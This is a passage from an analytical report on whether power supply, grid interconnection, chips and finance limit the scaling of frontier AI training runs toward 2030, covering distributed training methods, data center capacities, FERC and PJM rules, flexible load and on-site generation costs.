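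In a separate experiment, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. At 5 gigabits per second, sending one full 16-bit gradient for that model would take 38 seconds.

None of this shows that the efficiency loss disappears at the frontier. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, about 17,000 times fewer than Grok 4, and benchmark averages could hide a modest loss. Researchers still disagree about how serious the loss is. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) assumes that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the sites' results less well, although it also cites evidence that the method can match data parallelism. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), sites keep their copies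 of the model only approximately in agreement, which reduces waiting. Its results range from comparable to the original method's to closely matching them.

Small companies and volunteers use these techniques to train over the ordinary internet. Their largest pretraining runs have used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI does not expect these groups to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they are unlikely to gather enough chips.

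### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining because much of the work is generating answers, which a program then scores. A site that only generates answers needs a recent copy of the model, but it doesn't have to exchange gradients with other sites. It can send back the finished text, which is far smaller than a gradient.

The copy can also be slightly out of date. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites often generate answers with a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new parameters arrive. The company Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines contributing. Generating answers took four times as much compute as training, so about 80% of the work needed no fast connection. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

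Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case for its 10 GW design by assuming that the whole training run is pretraining. If developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, they will need less bandwidth between sites. The sites that update the model would still have to synchronize, but they could be a small part of the total.

### Power and chips

Splitting a run across sites changes where it connects to the grid but doesn't reduce the power it needs. A 10 GW run takes 10 GW whether it uses one site or 23, and it uses slightly more energy at 23 if exchanges between sites make it last longer. Splitting helps when a site or region can't deliver enough power, but not when the whole country is short of generation. It also doesn't make the chips cheaper, which is why EPRI concludes that distributed training cannot keep runs growing indefinitely. The 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's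 design would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world had in October 2025.

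## Whether the grid can supply the power, and whether a shortage would stop scaling

The largest AI data centers can already draw more than the 300 to 500 MW that the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, probably needed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Cooling adds about 20% at the big cloud companies' sites, so New Carlisle can draw about 1.24 GW in total.

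The largest sites under construction are about twice that size.

| Site | IT power when complete | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

With cooling, Fairwater Wisconsin would draw about 2.7 GW, enough for the 1 to 2 GW training run that Epoch forecast for 2028. The low end of the 2030 forecast, 4 GW, is about 1.5 times that draw. The high end, 16 GW, is more than the 11 to 13 GW that all five sites could supply together, and the sites belong to competing companies.

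Most sites also run experiments and serve customers, so a site's capacity doesn't equal a training run's demand. Epoch AI adds a site to its list only once construction has started, so the largest site of 2030 may not be on the list yet. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the historic baseline for training runs. Fairwater's schedule implies slower growth, doubling about every 16 months.

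Uptime Intelligence, a data center research group, expects operators to use only about a quarter of the power planned for giant sites. That estimate looks too low for the projects that are furthest along. New Carlisle already has 54% of its planned capacity in operation and Colossus 2 has 62%, although neither site necessarily draws all the power its operating capacity allows. The estimate is more plausible for projects that have only been announced.

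### Generating capacity

EPRI projects that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity in 2030, depending on how many projects get built. In the low scenario, most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by then. In the high scenario, all of both groups are running, plus 30% of those in early planning. Data centers would use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours a year, or 43 to 90 GW on average, compared with about 21 GW in 2024. EPRI expects natural gas to provide most of the new generation in the near term. In the high scenario, developers would have to build gas plants more than twice as fast as they have recently. EPRI concludes that the grid can support the growth but that timing is a major challenge.

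The shortage is already visible in some regions. PJM runs the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. These figures come from *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states.

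PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available. Its auction for 2027/28 fell 6,623 MW short of its target, POWER Magazine reported. The target includes a reserve for plant failures and extreme weather, so the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't mean that 6.6 GW of demand will go unmet. PJM planned an emergency purchase of extra supply for autumn 2026 but delayed it after FERC approved only part of the plan, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

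### Transmission, connection and equipment

A region can have enough power plants and still be unable to supply a new data center. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) uses this case to argue that America has the electricity but can't deliver it. Overloaded lines often force operators to run expensive local plants when cheaper ones are available elsewhere. This inefficiency cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

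Before a large project can connect to the grid, the grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand, identifies the lines and substations that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to pay for the upgrades. If it withdraws, the operator may have to redo its studies of projects behind it in the queue, because those studies included the upgrades. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. The median power plant waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005.

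Data centers wait in a separate queue with the same problem. In October 2025, ERCOT had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centers, while the highest demand it had ever served was 85.9 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but ERCOT still has to work out which ones are serious.

Connection is a bottleneck, as Works in Progress argues, but generation and delivery are harder to separate than its argument implies. PJM is short of generation partly because power plants are still waiting to be connected. By the magazine's account, PJM's 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects delayed for five years or more had been connected. In August 2026, PJM accepted 715 generation projects, totaling 201.5 GW, into a new process that should complete its studies in one to two years. FERC has also approved a fast track for up to ten large generation projects a year,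 PJM (2026) reported.

Equipment problems can delay a project even after the operator approves it. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity before it reaches the servers, have been so scarce that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own, a manager there told The Information. At other US sites, a transformer from China had to be rebuilt and a gas pipeline ran out of capacity. Projects that generate power on site don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they still have to wait for this equipment.

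### Federal rules for large loads

In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users larger than 20 MW. One question was whether the grid operator could study a flexible load, meaning one that agrees to cut its draw when the grid is strained, within 60 days. FERC did not write a single national rule. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional operators either to justify their existing rules or to propose new ones. FERC asked them to address:

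- faster applications and studies for large users;
- who pays for grid upgrades;
- data centers that share a site with a power plant;
- new services for flexible loads;
- studies of power plants built to serve a nearby data center.

The orders do not themselves change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. They also impose nothing on utilities outside the regional operators, according to Linklaters. Of the three biggest operating AI sites, only New Carlisle is on a grid that the orders cover. Abilene is on ERCOT's grid, which the orders do not reach, and the Tennessee Valley Authority supplies Memphis.

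Five of the six operators have submitted proposals, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). PJM filed its own on November 16. Under the plan, PJM would study power plants and large users together and cut the expected interconnection process time from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Developers would have to show earlier that their projects are ready and put up money sooner. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Faster studies would help projects planned for 2029 and 2030, but the lines would still have to be built after the studies.

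### The case that power is the bottleneck

Many people in the industry describe electricity as the main limit on AI. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that every future data center will be "power-limited". Anthropic argued in 2025 that the US AI industry would need 50 GW by 2028, two years earlier than forecast in EPRI's white paper. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity.

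These companies have an interest in faster permits and new power plants, so their statements are weaker evidence than their spending. xAI's turbines show that the grid was too slow in Memphis and that a company with enough money could generate its own power instead.

### Paying more for power

Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that by 2030 a single site could supply 1 to 5 GW for training and a network of distant sites 2 to 45 GW. New Carlisle has already passed the bottom of the single-site range. Epoch AI's December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, went further, arguing that developers can afford to pay far more than the market price for electricity because it is a small share of the cost of a data center full of chips.

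In Epoch AI's 10 GW distributed design, each gigawatt costs $15 billion for servers and $9 billion for buildings. If the servers last 5 years and the buildings 15, that is $3.6 billion a year before interest. A 1 GW site averaging 70% of its peak draw uses 6.1 terawatt-hours a year.

| Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Share of total cost | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
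| $60 | $0.37 billion | 9% | – |
| $120 | $0.74 billion | 17% | 9% |
| $180 | $1.10 billion | 23% | 19% |

Paying three times as much for power raises a developer's total costs by less than a fifth. Waiting for power is much more expensive, because a finished 1 GW site that stands idle loses about $300 million a month in the value of its servers and buildings, nearly as much as a year of electricity at $60.

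On-site power fits within these prices. If gas plants cost $2,500 per kilowatt and the developer builds 1.5 GW of them, so that the site can keep running when some are out of service, they add $3.75 billion, or 16% of the cost of the data center. If capital costs 10% of that sum a year and fuel costs $35 per megawatt-hour, the power costs about $96 per megawatt-hour.

Solar power with batteries costs about the same. In a sunny place, supplying an average of 700 MW takes about 3.5 GW of panels, plus 11 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without sun. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is $5.7 billion, or $94 per megawatt-hour at the same capital charge. Backup for long cloudy periods would add to the cost.

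The argument is stronger for a single company than for the industry as a whole. One company can pay more to avoid waiting for a slow grid, but higher prices don't immediately produce more turbines, transformers or pipelines. If every developer bids for the same equipment, some will still have to wait. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, so competition for that equipment is likely to be strong.

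### Flexible load

Grids have to meet peak demand, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the year. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data center that cuts its power use during peak hours could use that spare capacity without requiring a new power plant.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new load the US grid could take on if that load could be cut when demand is high. They took hourly demand for 22 US grid regions and treated each region's past peak as the most it could supply. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below that peak. If these cuts totaled 0.25% of the energy the new load would otherwise use in a year, the regions could take on 76 GW, about a tenth of national peak demand.

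The 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, but the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. Even if all 22 hours fell within one 100-day training run, they would lengthen it by less than 1%. A developer can also avoid the interruption with backup generators or batteries.

The estimate is a rough upper limit on what flexibility alone could do. It does not account for bottlenecks on power lines, and it assumes that existing plants will be available whenever demand is below the historical peak, although some shut down for maintenance in milder months. The spare capacity is spread across the country, so a national total of 76 GW does not guarantee that the grid in a given location can supply a 4 GW campus. AI data centers would also have to share that capacity with other new users, including factories and electric vehicles.

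Grid operators have accepted the idea only in part. SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central US, has created a conditional service for large loads, which FERC cited as a model in June. In PJM, FERC has set terms for new services to data centers that share a site with a power plant (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). One of these services lets a data center connect before grid upgrades are finished. Until they are, the data center pays for transmission but not for guaranteed generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

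PJM had less success with a broader plan to cut off large users that didn't bring new generation. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The services FERC asked for in June are for users willing to cut back. PJM included such services in its November filing, so FERC's decision on that filing will matter for flexible load as well as study times.

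Data centers can leave the grid quickly. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on PJM's network, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The unplanned switch disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern US. Flexible load helps only if the grid operator controls when demand drops. EPRI is running nine demonstrations of flexible load with Google, Microsoft, Meta and others, but its 2030 projections do not include any benefit from flexibility.

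### The risk of building too much

The energy analyst Amory Lovins has warned instead about building unneeded power plants. He thinks the growth of AI's electricity use is limited and highly uncertain, and that forecasts of it serve to justify gas, coal and nuclear plants that nobody needs. If a data center never opens, or opens and fails, other customers may have to pay for the power supply built for it.

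PJM's emergency purchase suggests that he has a point about the forecasts. PJM originally aimed to buy 6,800 MW. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The purchase could shrink by more than 90% without any new power plants. FERC's concern with who pays for upgrades is partly a response to the same risk that forecast demand won't appear.

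But the sites Epoch AI tracks are real, and a region can have both too many speculative requests and too little power. If utilities become more cautious because some forecasts proved too high, the developers who do build will wait longer.

### Chips and finance

A training run also needs chips and money, and going by the cost figures above, both are bigger obstacles than the price of power. At $24 billion per gigawatt, the data centers for a 4 GW run would cost $96 billion. Those for a 16 GW run would cost $384 billion, compared with about $60 billion for on-site gas plants to power them. That $384 billion is more than Bloomberg expected all the big cloud companies to invest in AI data centers in 2025.

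Chip supply looks similar. A 16 GW training run would use roughly as much power as all the AI chips added worldwide in 2025, and a 4 GW run would use a quarter as much. Chip production will be higher by 2030, but every developer will want a share.

The evidence from 2026 does not point to one main limit on scaling everywhere. If power were the main limit, delivered chips would be piling up unused. Epoch AI's sales figures can't show whether this is happening, because they count chips before they come online. The rapid growth of the largest sites suggests that most well-funded developers are finding power, though often later than they wanted. Finance is also vulnerable to shocks. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf but probably wouldn't derail the expansion of AI computing.

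Sites already under construction are large enough for a training run of 1 to 2 GW in 2028. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need either a bigger campus than any now being built or two linked ones, and the decision to go ahead probably depends more on whether the model is worth $100 billion of hardware than on whether the power exists. A 16 GW run would strain the supply of power, chips and finance at once.

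A power shortage would slow scaling before stopping it. If the largest run could get only half the power it needed, it would be ten or eleven months behind a trend of 2.2-fold growth a year. The developer could make up some of the loss by training for longer or using chips that would otherwise run experiments or serve customers. Growth would stop only if the power supply stopped growing.
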